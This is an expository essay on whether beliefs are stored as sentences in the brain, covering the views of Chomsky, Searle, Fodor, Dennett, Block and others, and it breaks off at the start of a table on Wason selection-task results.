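In 1960 Dennett, then a student at Harvard, asked the philosopher W. V. Quine which of his critics to read, and Quine sent him to Chomsky. Quine had challenged Chomsky by distinguishing rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it, and he held that a rule guides people only if they consciously apply it. Speakers do not consciously apply Chomsky's rules, so Quine thought that the rules merely fit their behaviour.

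More than one set of rules may fit the same sentences. One grammar might divide "The boys took the books" into [the boys] [took the books], and another into [the boys took] [the books]. Quine asked what could make it true that a speaker was using one grammar rather than the other if both allowed exactly the same sentences.

Further sentences can help us choose between theories. In "The boys took the books, and the girls did too", the word "did" stands for "took the books", which is some reason to treat those words as a unit. Chomsky's more general reply was that linguists have other kinds of evidence, including evidence from how children learn, from the brain, and from other languages. If all children start with the same capacity, a discovery about Japanese can count against a proposed grammar of English. More than one theory may still fit all this evidence, but that is true in every science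 and is no special reason to deny that the rules are real.

A silent element that affects pronunciation would be good evidence for unconscious computation. A review of Chomsky's *Rules and Representations* in The New York Review of Books gives a well-known example. People often shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to meet?" but not in "Who do you want to meet Bill?" Chomsky's explanation was that "who" leaves a silent trace in the place it came from. In the second question, that place is between "want" and "to", so the two words are not adjacent and cannot run together. If this is right, the trace is more than a convenience of the theory. But other linguists have explained the same facts without a trace, for instance by treating "wanna" as a separate verb with its own restrictions.

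Dennett's comparison with a bird's wing, which conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, offers an alternative to both of Quine's options. It fits the rule about the eagles surprisingly well. On Chomsky's account, people depend on structure because the system has no access to word order. They would then obey the rule because of how the system is built, without needing to store it anywhere. Chomsky also denied that his use of Merge meant that there are sets in the brain, just as chemists who draw benzene as a ring do not expect to see the diagram in a test tube.

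The comparison fits the silent copies less well. Chomsky wrote that such abstract elements are "really present in the internal computation". This is a claim about a process, since it implies that something in the brain corresponds to the second "which book" while a person is forming that question, and a wing has nothing comparable. Chomsky was therefore committed to more inner structure than Dennett's example requires, though to less than a list of rules in the head.

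### Searle's two objections

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that Chomsky's rules could not be mental. According to his Connection Principle of 1990, an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. A sleeping person can believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because they can think so when they wake. People who haven't read linguistics cannot bring the rule about brackets to mind in this way.

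Searle's reason was that a mental state presents its object under a particular description. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O. While this desire is unconscious, nothing is going on except nerve cell activity, and Searle thought no fact about nerve cells could make it a desire for water rather than for H₂O. In his view, it is a desire for water because it could become a conscious desire for water but not a conscious desire for H₂O.

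Chomsky replied that the principle was hard even to state coherently, and that it would exclude much of what scientists have discovered. His example from vision was the psychologist Donald Hoffman's "rigidity rule". People interpret a changing image as a rigid three-dimensional object whenever they can, so when a few dots move in the right way on a flat screen, they see a solid object turning in space. They have no more access to this rule than to the rule about the eagles. Searle could accept the experiments and say that they reveal biological processes that are not mental. The disagreement would then be largely about the word "mental", and would have little bearing on whether the brain computes the structure of sentences.

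Searle's other, deeper objection, made in his address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, was that nothing is a computer, or a sentence, unless someone interprets it as one. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it, but whether a voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 depends on a convention. With a suitable convention, the molecules in a large enough wall could count as running the word-processing program WordStar. Searle concluded that the language of thought hypothesis was incoherent, because there could be no unknown sentences in the head to discover. If he is right, Dennett's description of brains as syntactic engines faces the same problem.

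The example of the wall is not very convincing, because a computer running WordStar would have done something different if the user had pressed another key, and the wall would not. Searle knew of this reply and granted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he insisted that symbols would still depend on an observer. It is not clear how much this point weakens Chomsky's view. If some state of the brain regularly differs between the two questions about painters and explains why people answer them differently, a scientist who finds it has learned something, whether or not it is a "symbol".

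### Chomsky and Dennett in person

In March 1978 Dennett hosted a debate at Tufts University about the prospects of artificial intelligence. Chomsky and Fodor attacked the field, and Schank and Terry Winograd defended it. Schank had proposed the restaurant script, and Winograd's best-known program carried out typed instructions about toy blocks. Dennett, who was on Minsky's side, described the debate in his 1988 essay and again, in nearly the same words, in *Chomsky Contra Darwin*.

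The critics focused on Schank's attempt to give a computer the miscellaneous knowledge that people rely on in conversation. According to Dennett, they began by arguing that the project was a conceptual mistake. By the end, Chomsky had conceded that Schank might be right, and that people might understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices. But Chomsky held that psychology would then not be "interesting", as it would be if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or no laws at all. If it had none, he thought people would do better to read novels, and he preferred Jane Austen to Schank. Minsky replied that psychology might be like engineering, a possibility he thought only a humanities professor at MIT could overlook.

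Dennett thought that Chomsky found engineering beneath the dignity of the mind. That is a guess about his motives, and Chomsky's later work gives a more respectable reason for his preference. He believed that one very simple operation explained many facts about language, including some that make it awkward to use. People who hear "The horse raced past the barn fell" usually take it for a mistake, although it is grammatical and means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. We can ask "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?", but not "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?", although the thought makes sense. Chomsky argued that when simple computation conflicts with easy communication, language always favors simple computation, and he compared the origin of such a system to the formation of a snowflake. Dennett could reply that we should expect awkward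 results from a gadget. In any case, a simple grammar would not show that the knowledge Schank was trying to capture is also simple.

The second exchange took place in 1980, when the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Chomsky's article "Rules and Representations" with comments from other researchers. Chomsky argued that children do not so much learn a language as grow one, with experience setting a few switches. In his comment, *Passing the Buck to Biology*, Dennett (1980) did not dispute this. He compared it to the astronomer Fred Hoyle's idea that life began somewhere other than Earth. If Hoyle is right, biologists can't study the origin of life here. Similarly, if Chomsky is right, psychologists can't study the origin of grammar by watching children, and must leave much of the explanation to evolutionary biology "at its most speculative".

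This was the same demand that Dennett made of any theory that assumes intelligence, that someone must eventually explain where the intelligence comes from. By his account, Chomsky missed the point, and it took Dennett years to see why. Chomsky did not expect natural selection to explain the language faculty. In 1972 he had written that one could safely attribute it to natural selection as long as one realised that "there is no substance to this assertion", and he later suggested that physical laws applying to a complex brain might be responsible. In 2016 his best guess was that a slight rewiring of the brain had produced Merge fairly suddenly. Dennett found this evasive, though he thought Chomsky was much closer to the truth about innateness than Chomsky's opponents were.

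In a letter to The New York Review of Books after Dennett's book appeared, Chomsky described "frantic efforts" to defend Darwin's idea from people who did not regard it as dangerous or even, at that level of discussion, particularly controversial. He thought these efforts hardly merited comment.

### What Chomsky thought of belief as a scientific term

Chomsky used the word "belief" in an interview on chomsky.info, where "cognition" was his general term for every system of belief, knowledge, understanding and perception. But he doubted that everyday words refer to the things a science needs. He borrowed an example from Aristotle, who observed that a house is partly its stones and timbers and partly its purpose of giving shelter, so we cannot identify a house from its materials alone. Chemists say "water" in conversation, but in their work they use technical terms that they hope correspond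 to something in nature.

In essays collected in *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), Chomsky drew a similar conclusion about the mind. He saw no reason to expect a scientific theory of it to use everyday notions such as belief and desire, just as physics doesn't use the everyday notion of a table. He also doubted that science would have much to offer on how people use language to talk about the world. He still thought the mind should be studied like the rest of nature, and he complained that philosophers make demands of linguistics that they would never make of other sciences. For example, they ask whether people really know the rules of their language, but they don't ask this about the gut, which has about 100 million nerve cells in the small intestine alone.

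Dennett had some sympathy with the point about words. Chomsky cites his remark that some nouns are poor candidates for naming things. For example, we do things for someone's sake, but it would be silly to ask how many sakes there are. Dennett had used the same example in 1969 to suggest that a noun for something mental need not name an object in the brain. He later defended belief as a real pattern in what people do, while Chomsky treated it as an everyday notion and studied something else.

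Chomsky's position therefore gives limited help to either side on claim 2. If I-language works as he thought, the brain builds sentence-like expressions whenever people use language. This leaves open whether a person's belief that there is milk in the fridge consists in having one of those expressions stored. That is a question about belief, and Chomsky did not think linguists had to answer it.

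## Do beliefs have to be sentences stored in the head?

Fodor thought that beliefs are sentences stored in the head, at least when they are actively guiding what someone does. On his theory, a person who believes there is milk in the fridge has an inner sentence with that meaning in what philosophers call the "belief box". The box stands for a way of using a sentence, as a premise about how things are, rather than for a region of the brain. If the same sentence were in the "desire box", the person would want there to be milk in the fridge and might go out to buy some. As Klempner (1997) noted in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, this implies that someone with the right scanner and enough psychology could point to part of a man's brain and truthfully say, "That's his belief that snow is white."

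### Fodor's arguments

Fodor began from the fact that we constantly predict what people will do from what they believe and want, and are usually right. He thought the best explanation was that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour in roughly the way we suppose. He wrote that if his wanting something was not literally responsible for his reaching for it, then "it's the end of the world". A sentence in the brain would be a physical thing, so it could cause a hand to move.

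The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that beliefs and desires must be causes. Suppose a prospector wants to find gold and also wants to get away from his creditors, but he goes west because of the gold. Both reasons would justify the trip, so something else must make the gold his actual reason. Davidson's answer was that the desire for gold caused him to go. Fodor's theory makes this easy to picture, since on that theory the inner sentence about gold helped produce the decision and the one about creditors did not.

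The argument from success shows that something in the brain keeps track of roughly what we attribute to people, but not that there is a separate item for each belief. For a long time Fodor could reply that nobody had described any other way for the brain to keep track of this. That reply became much weaker in the 1980s, when connectionist networks began to do some of the same things without any obvious sentences.

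His other arguments are about structure. People can understand a seemingly unlimited number of sentences they have never met before. Linguists explain this productivity by supposing that we know a limited stock of words and some rules for combining them. We can also think thoughts that nobody has had before, so perhaps thoughts have parts too. But a sceptic can point out that a person with a finite brain and a finite life will only ever have a finite number of thoughts.

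Fodor therefore relied more on systematicity, which doesn't require people to be capable of infinitely many thoughts. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". If people learned English by memorising whole sentences, as a tourist does from a phrase book, they could easily understand one without the other. Systematicity makes sense if the two sentences have the same parts in a different order. Fodor argued that belief works in the same way, so beliefs must also have parts that can be rearranged. He admitted that he had to defend the claim that thought is systematic, but he took the step from there to inner structure "for free", because he knew of no other explanation.

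### Looking for sentence-like structure

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defended the language of thought on different grounds. They think that systematicity is good evidence where it exists, but they did not want to depend on it. Instead they listed six properties that make a representation language-like:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete parts | We can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. |
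| Independent roles | "John" is the same part whether John is the one who loves or the one who is loved. |
| Predicates | One part describes another, and the result is true or false. |
| Logical operators | There are parts that mean "not", "and", "or" and "if". |
| Use in inference | The mind draws conclusions from the representation automatically, without help from a spoken language. |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for bottles in general, without a particular shape or colour. |

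A format can have some of these six properties without the others. A map, for instance, has parts, but moving a tree on it also changes the tree's distance from everything else. It would be surprising if all six kept appearing together in very different areas of psychology unless the mind used something like a language.

Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which people learn invented words. In one by Steven Piantadosi and his colleagues, people might have to work out from examples that a "wudsy" is the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers compared people's guesses with those of several computer models. Models that stored only simple features or remembered examples matched people's guesses poorly. Models with a single logical operator, from which they had to build all the others, did better. Models that started with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and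 only if" did better still, and adding words like "every" and "some" improved the fit again.

The subjects in such experiments already speak a language, and they may be using it to solve the puzzle. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and his colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by asking people to pick the odd shape out of a group. They tested French adults, French kindergartners, and Himba adults in Africa who had no formal schooling and no words for geometric shapes. A model that described each shape by a list of properties, such as symmetry, matched their performance better than the image-recognition networks the team tried. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that a different network might match people's performance.

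Defenders of sentence-like beliefs draw their best evidence from vision. When we follow a moving object, the visual system keeps a temporary record of it, which psychologists call an object file. People can follow several dots among many others while the dots change colour, and even after forgetting their colours. They may remember whether a book was open and forget its colour, or the reverse. If two objects pass close together, people sometimes remember a feature of one as belonging to the other. This is what we would expect if the record has one part for the object and another for the feature, as a sentence does. It also happens when people keep their inner speech busy by repeating a word. Infants too young to talk can lose track of what an object looked like while still registering that there is an object.

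These findings make it hard to maintain that all sentence-like structure comes from speaking a language. But an object file is about something in view and lasts only briefly, whereas the belief that there is milk in the fridge may last all day, and we can use it when thinking about breakfast or making a shopping list. So far the evidence for a language of perception is rather better than the evidence for a permanent store of sentences.

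### Sentences without proofs

Even if the brain uses inner sentences, it does not have to be a theorem prover, because it could use them for things other than deduction.

Many of the models in the wudsy experiments combine a language of thought with probability. These models treat each possible definition as a hypothesis, give shorter definitions a higher starting probability, and update the probabilities as examples come in. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a learner is comparing two hypotheses, "a wudsy is blue" and "a wudsy is blue or green". The learner starts by thinking the shorter one is four times as likely, and expects either hypothesis, if true, to give the right label nine times out of ten.

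The learner then sees a green object and hears someone call it a wudsy. The hypothesis "blue" gave this a probability of 0.1, and "blue or green" gave it 0.9. To get the new odds, we multiply:

*4 × 0.1 : 1 × 0.9 = 4 : 9*

The longer definition is now ahead. After a second green wudsy, the odds are 4 to 81, and the learner is about 95 per cent sure of it.

The two definitions are sentences with logical structure, but the learner has not proved either of them. A theorem prover with the premises "all wudsies are blue", "nothing is both blue and green" and "this green thing is a wudsy" would derive a contradiction, from which classical logic allows it to derive anything. The probabilistic learner instead becomes less confident in one sentence and more confident in another. If such models continue to fit human learning, they are fairly good evidence for claim 2, that the brain stores beliefs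 as sentence-like items. They give no support to claim 3, that thinking is deduction over those items.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that people make some logical inferences automatically, such as concluding B from "A or B" and "not A". They hold that the rules for these inferences are part of how the mind works rather than stored as further sentences. McCarthy drew the same lesson from Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise, so a defender of inner sentences must also accept some tacit know-how.

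### What nerve cells can carry

In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers separates two claims that Fodor made together. One is that thoughts have language-like structure, an idea at least as old as the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham. The other is that thinking is computation over symbols, of the kind a digital computer performs. Chalmers opposes only the second, and takes Quilty-Dunn and colleagues to be defending the first.

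Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, makes a similar distinction and asks which version nerve cells could support. A digital computer works on strings of separate digits, which all its parts must be able to store, copy and recognise. Nerve cells send electrical pulses called spikes. A spike resembles a digit in that it either happens or doesn't, but the rate and exact timing of spikes also matter, and these vary by degrees. Piccinini concludes that the evidence rules out Fodor's version, in which the brain computes much as a digital computer does.

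Defenders of Fodor often reply that neuroscience can explain only how the brain implements a program, and that the program itself is a subject for psychology. Piccinini answers that a program can run only on material that has the right architecture, meaning an arrangement of parts suited to the program's steps. For example, someone who multiplies by adding up partial products needs somewhere to keep them.

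Fodor's defenders can reply to Piccinini that the voltages in a computer chip also vary by degrees. Engineers get digits from them by designing each part to ignore small differences, so that any voltage above a certain level counts as a 1. A brain could in principle do the same with groups of nerve cells. But Fodor's defenders need to find circuits that do this, because pointing out that it is possible is no longer enough.

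A structured code need not be digital. According to Piccinini, the activity of single neurons combines into patterns across large groups of neurons, and what a pattern represents depends largely on its parts and how they combine. He thinks that some of these patterns reflect the structure of natural language, mainly in thinking that depends on having a natural language, and that the brain processes them in ways that respond to much more than their grammar. That would fit Dennett's view, but it doesn't explain the infants' object files. Infants may need a structured code that is neither digital nor derived from natural language.

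### A queen that comes out too early

Dennett's best-known example against stored sentences comes from the designer of a chess program, who complained to him about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet while the rival program represented many other things explicitly, nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

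Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked how a program could have such a policy without a sentence for it. He first set aside an uninteresting case, in which the program has a rule for bringing out its highest-rated piece and, while playing, generates a written goal of bringing out the queen. The program would then contain a sentence, though nobody would find it by reading the program beforehand.

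The policy might instead come from the order in which the program does things. Cummins gives the example of a program that finds faults in electrical circuits and always tests the power supply before the capacitors. By the time it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be working, and the program can rely on this without recording it. A chess program might similarly consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no good move for the others. If its designers taught it to prefer aggressive moves, which are rare at the start of a game, it will reject the other pieces' moves and reach the queen too soon.

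A chess program's policy of getting its queen out early might also depend on its surroundings. Cummins's example is a set of directions to his house: two lefts, a right, then opposite the blue station wagon. The directions lead to the house, but nobody could work out its address from them without a map or a walk. Similarly, a chess program might try to control the centre of the board by tactics that good opponents can exploit by attacking its knights, which forces it to bring out the queen to protect them. If anyone has the goal of getting the queen out early, it is the opponent, and Cummins thought it misleading to say that the program believes anything about doing so.

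Finally, the program might simply carry out an instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins thought that in this case only the programmer has the belief, even though it might seem obvious that the program does. A rubber band stretches when pulled, but we do not credit it with knowing a rule about stretching. For Cummins, a belief has to be something the system represents, can use as a premise, and can check against evidence. The chess program's record of where the pieces are comes close to meeting this standard, but its instruction about the queen does not.

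Comparing two people with a toaster that won't start shows why he wanted the stricter standard. A repairer has the habit of checking the plug whenever an appliance won't start. A beginner believes that appliances don't start when they are unplugged, and has to work out from this that the plug is worth checking. The repairer is quicker, but the beginner can also use the same belief to make the toaster safe to clean or to stop a child from switching on the blender, and the repairer's habit alone wouldn't help with either.

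Fodor also answered the chess example in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He accepted that a program's general policies might be built in, and insisted only that the particular thoughts that cause a move, such as the thought that a knight is under attack, must be explicitly represented. The example refutes the idea that every true and useful statement of what a system "thinks" corresponds to a stored sentence, but it does not refute this version of Fodor's theory.

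It also raises some difficulty for Dennett's view. In *Get Real* (1994), a reply to his critics, Dennett wrote that no single predictive success counts for much, and that believers are systems we can predict "voluminously". By that standard, one bad habit with a queen is very weak evidence of a belief. He treated the ability to use a belief in many different inferences as an ideal that believers approach more or less closely, rather than a strict test. This seems a reasonable way to describe the difference between the repairer and the beginner, but it means that the best examples of belief will be the ones where Cummins expects to find a representation.

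### Know-how in the circuits

The repairer's habit and the chess program's policy are both examples of what Dennett called tacit representation. In a 1982 paper, he first distinguished explicit representations from those that are only implicit, which follow from explicit ones. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone who explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears. That person implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. Dennett then added tacit representation as a third kind, using a pocket calculator as his example.

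A calculator shows 4 after someone enters 2 + 2 because its makers used the laws of arithmetic to design circuits that give the right answers. The circuits conform to those laws, but the calculator does not look the answer up or deduce it from them.

To find a mate, a female cricket has to recognise the song of her own species, locate its source and walk there. The philosopher Andy Clark, drawing on research by Barbara Webb, describes how one mechanism does all three without needing separate information for each. The cricket's hearing tube carries sound well only at the frequency of the right song, and each burst of song makes her turn and walk towards it. Since the male keeps singing, she can correct her course as she goes. Clark saw nothing in this mechanism worth calling an internal representation.

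Spitzer disagrees about the word "representation". She adopts the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. The calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, and their makers built them for that purpose. Natural selection has done something similar for the cricket. Whether or not we call this representation, both examples show that a system can respond intelligently without storing the principles behind what it does.

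The calculator helps Dennett less than it first appears, though. He admitted that it explicitly represents the questions, the answers and some intermediate results. These representations have separate parts that keep their identity in different positions, so a calculator that can work out 7 − 2 can also work out 2 − 7. Its arithmetic is systematic because it applies tacit rules to explicit numerals, and Fodor could accept a mind that works this way. The cricket is a better case for Dennett, but it is much less versatile.

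### The dog unit and the lion

The most direct evidence against stored symbols comes from the networks mentioned earlier. They still recognise dogs after a researcher disables the unit that is active whenever the subject is dogs. If that unit were the symbol for a dog, the network should have lost the ability.

A defender of symbols can reply that a symbol might be a pattern spread over hundreds of units, so it could survive when the researcher disables one of them. Some storage systems similarly spread a file over several disks so that it survives when one fails. The experiment rules out only the view that a single unit is the symbol, which few people needed to hold.

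This reply does not answer Dennett's further point that a network applies the same operations to every unit, whether or not we can say what the unit stands for. A conventional program, by contrast, treats a symbol for dogs differently from a stray mark. We may notice that some of the network's units or patterns behave rather like symbols, but the mechanism does not treat them differently from the rest. A description of the network as a program that manipulates those symbols would be only approximately true. We cannot ignore the hardware, as we can with a conventional computer once we know the program, because the activity that looked like noise affects what the network does next.

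The disagreement is then about whether the brain can be described exactly in terms of symbols, as Fodor expected, or only roughly. The disabled unit illustrates well what a rough description might look like. But it comes from small artificial networks, and Dennett himself said in 1989 that connectionism might turn out to be "a seductive blind alley".

A network also seems to leave systematicity unexplained, since it could be trained to represent that John loves Mary without being able to represent that Mary loves John. Dennett answered that systematicity comes mostly from learning a public language, and that a monkey can think a lion wants to eat it without being able to think of eating the lion. Fodor and McLaughlin had made a similar claim about inference, that no creature can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Dennett thought this was false of some monkeys too. He asked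 what use a bat would have for first-order logic. We know why a bat needs sonar, but nobody has identified a problem in its life that requires formal logic.

The lion is not a completely fair example. A monkey may never think of eating a lion because it has no reason to, so we learn little about whether it could. A better test would use two monkeys, either of which might threaten the other. If an onlooker could register that the first was threatening the second but could never register the reverse, Dennett would have a much stronger case.

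There may be a simpler explanation of systematicity that suits Dennett better. To credit someone with the belief that John loves Mary, we need evidence that they can tell John from Mary and the lover from the loved. A person who can do all that already has most of what it takes to believe that Mary loves John. Klempner also argued that Dennett's approach is consistent with systematic belief. The simpler explanation shows why we would never call someone who lacked this ability a believer, but it does not explain how the brain makes the ability possible, which is what Fodor wanted to know.

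Dennett later tried to use the same phenomenon against stored sentences. In *Get Real* he accepted, as an ideal that all believers approximate, the philosopher Gareth Evans's idea that a thinker should be able to combine any of its concepts freely. He then suggested that it would be very hard for programs like CYC, which he called a "belief box", to meet this ideal. The argument is weak if it is about forming thoughts, because anyone who can write Loves(John, Mary) in CYC's language can also write Loves(Mary, John). The argument is better if being able to think something includes knowing what to do about it, because CYC could store a new sentence without being able to put it to any sensible use.

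### Whether a belief needs something to match it

If Dennett is right, a person can truly have a belief even though nothing in their brain corresponds to that particular belief. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in the early 1980s, describes Dennett's example of two robots that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth has internal processes modelled closely on Mary's, while Sally runs a quite different program and differs from Mary in her delays and errors, for example. Dennett held that Mary's beliefs and desires predict Sally's actions as well as Ruth's, so we should attribute them to both robots. At the time he was willing to call beliefs "idealized fictions", and Stich complained that Dennett often made bold claims and then seemed to take them back.

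In 1988 Stich argued that Dennett could not go on holding this middle position, because he saw no outcome of brain research that would make beliefs real only in Dennett's milder sense. In his view, if the best theory of the brain turns out to be one of sentences and rules, Fodor is right and beliefs are fully real. If it is a connectionist theory from which we can recover the sentences and rules, as we can recover parts of chemistry from physics, beliefs are still fully real, since a successful reduction does not abolish what it explains. If it is a connectionist theory with no plausible way to match its parts to beliefs, he thought we should admit that there are no beliefs.

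Stich did not think that our continuing to talk about beliefs would show that they exist. An atheist lawyer can still speak of acts of God. Nor did he think it was enough that such talk predicts behaviour, because false theories often predict well. Epicycles, small circles that turned on larger ones, do not exist, but ancient astronomers used them to predict the positions of the planets fairly accurately.

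Dennett replied by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity. It is true that a chair has a centre of gravity, and the chair will fall over if that point is no longer above its legs. Yet nobody can cut the chair open and take its centre of gravity out, and the matter at that point, if there is any, is no different from the rest. In *Get Real* he made a similar point about the word "herbivore". Some immensely long description in terms of atoms fits all and only the herbivores. Nobody will ever write it down, but biologists do not conclude that herbivores are unreal.

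This answers Stich's claim that there is no room between the two positions. A word can be true of something without naming one of its parts, so failing to find parts of the brain that match our beliefs would not show that nobody has beliefs. It is less clear that beliefs are more like centres of gravity than epicycles. We accept centres of gravity because mechanics explains why an extended object moves as if its weight acted at one point. To be as sure of beliefs, Dennett needs an explanation of why a brain without matching parts behaves as if it had them. Such an explanation would loosely resemble Stich's second outcome, but without the neat correspondence he had in mind.

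The comparison also has a drawback. According to Klempner, Dennett would accept that people have beliefs but deny, for complicated reasons, that beliefs cause people's actions. She wanted to keep both claims. Dennett can say something about Davidson's prospector by asking what the man would have done if someone had paid his debts. If he would still have gone west, and would have stayed at home had there been no gold, then the gold was his reason. But if either the gold or the debts would have been enough alone, Fodor would still expect a fact about the brain to determine which one moved him, while Dennett would probably say there was no such fact.

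Dennett took a similar attitude to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a city called Londres, and comes to believe that it is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and comes to believe that London is not pretty. He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. Philosophers have written hundreds of pages on whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Dennett thought that we know exactly what state of mind Pierre is in and only lack a tidy way to report it, because talk of propositional attitudes greatly oversimplifies.

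That is a sensible reaction to the demand for a single correct list of Pierre's beliefs. But a theory of inner sentences handles his case rather well. It can give Pierre two unconnected names for the city, each in its own sentence. McCarthy dealt with Tom and the two pizza parlours this way, and the approach predicts that Pierre will answer differently when asked in French and in English.

### A machine that only looks things up

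For Dennett, anything we can predict well enough from the intentional stance is a believer. In 1981, Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that seems to be a counterexample. It is designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. McCarthy had mentioned the same idea in passing in 1956.

Block's machine needs a very large team of programmers to list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its next line. After each further reply from the judge, the machine picks again from the conversations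 that begin with everything typed so far, until the hour is up.

The machine replies to anything the judge says as sensibly as Aunt Bertha would. But Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and wrote it down. Block compared the machine to a man who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, until we find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

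Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but not that inner sentences have to produce it. He imagined Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work very differently, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument rules out at least one kind of mechanism and leaves many others open, so it threatens Dennett's account of belief but gives little support to Fodor's.

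A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour already shows its lack of intelligence, so we do not need to look inside. The machine seems to differ from an intelligent person because it knows nothing that happened after the programmers finished their list. Block had already replied that an intelligent person might also be out of touch, like Robinson Crusoe on his island.

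Dennett did not think the machine was worth much attention, since nobody could build it. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the judge has only a thousand possible remarks at each turn. After 27 turns, there are 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, different series of remarks, which is more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Get Real* Dennett compared worrying about such a machine to asking whether a cow could give birth to a shark, and to asking physicists what they would call an object that attracted iron but had none of the internal structure of a magnet. The physicists would reply that they had more important things to worry about, because their theory of magnetism would have been refuted.

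His second reply was that looking things up is often intelligent. A ship's navigator takes a book of tables to avoid doing difficult trigonometry at sea. If we learned that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night preparing witty answers to things people might say, we might be a little disappointed, but the wit would still be his. The intelligence in Block's machine is likewise real, though somebody exercised it earlier.

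But Wilde thought of his own jokes, and the machine did not. Dennett admitted that if we looked inside the machine, we might be unsure who the intelligent agent was, which is close to what Block wanted to show. The first reply is better. Dennett can say that in our universe nothing will converse like a person for long unless it has a suitably complicated interior. He had agreed with Fodor that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs, because there have to be parts that can change as the beliefs do. That is believable, but it replaces a definition on which behaviour alone is enough for belief with a discovery about what it takes to behave like a believer.

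### Predicting and explaining

McCarthy complained that a science should do more than predict, and Fodor made a similar criticism of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had taught Dennett at Oxford. Fodor used an advertising slogan that called Wheaties the breakfast of champions. If asked why Wheaties are the breakfast of champions, a dietician will mention vitamins, while a follower of Ryle will answer that many champions eat them for breakfast. The second answer explains what the slogan means, but not how eating Wheaties could help someone become a champion. Fodor thought that Dennett had likewise said what it means to have a belief without explaining how having one works.

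Dennett replied that the intentional stance sometimes explains what nothing else can. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he gave the example of two black boxes connected by a wire. One has two buttons, and the other has a red light and a green light. Pressing the first button always turns on the red light, and pressing the second always turns on the green one. The scientists who study the boxes find that each press sends a long string of 0s and 1s along the wire, hardly ever the same string twice. They can trace every step from the button to the light, but they cannot find what all the strings that turn on the red light have in common.

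The statements that the first button sends are all true. Each box contains a computer with a large store of information about the world. The first button makes one computer send a statement it takes to be true, and the second makes it send one it takes to be false. The other computer works out what the statement means and checks it against its own information. Scientists who could predict every flash from physics alone would see a simple regularity but not know why it held.

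The example shows that an explanation can need words like "true" and "believes". But it is an odd choice for Dennett, because the boxes work by storing statements and checking them. Fodor could say that the explanation succeeds because there really are sentences inside. To make the point about brains, Dennett would need a pair of boxes that agreed about the world without storing anything like a statement. Connectionist networks might be such boxes, but the example does not show that they are.

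Dennett wrote that we should start with the regularities in what people do and then look for "a theory of the innards that can account for all that regularity". He did not claim that the intentional stance itself explains the machinery. He also thought that differences inside people can show in their behaviour. He imagined twins who recognise faces by different methods, one by checking a list of features and the other by taking in the face as a whole. Nobody would notice the difference in daily life, but an experimenter could devise faces that only one twin recognised, and the twins would then have different beliefs about whom they had seen. Sally's delays and errors could reveal her inner workings in the same way. If people reason by deduction from stored sentences, their mistakes should be the kind a theorem prover makes.

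## What experiments show about human reasoning

Formal rules of inference apply to a sentence because of its form, not its subject matter. A theorem prover that can check a rule about letters and numbers can therefore check a rule of the same form about beer. But people find the rule about beer much easier to check, and psychologists have argued for decades about why.

### Four cards and a rule

The argument began with a puzzle that Peter Wason, a psychologist in London, devised in the 1960s. A person sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and learns that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule to test is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The person must choose only the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

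The answer is D and 7. The D would break the rule if it had a number other than 3 on its back, and the 7 would break it if it had a D on its back. Turning over the 3 is pointless, because the rule allows any letter behind it.

In an early version of the Wason selection task, which used vowels and even numbers, only 5 of 128 students (about 4 per cent) chose the correct cards, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. 46 per cent chose the vowel and the even number, and 33 per cent chose only the vowel.

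Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments of this kind. They sorted them by whether the rule was abstract, like the one about D and 3, everyday, such as a rule about how someone travels to a certain city, or deontic, which means that it was about what people may or must do. These are the shares of the four main selections, leaving out rarer ones:

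| Cards chosen | Abstract (104 experiments) | Everyday (44) | Deontic (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
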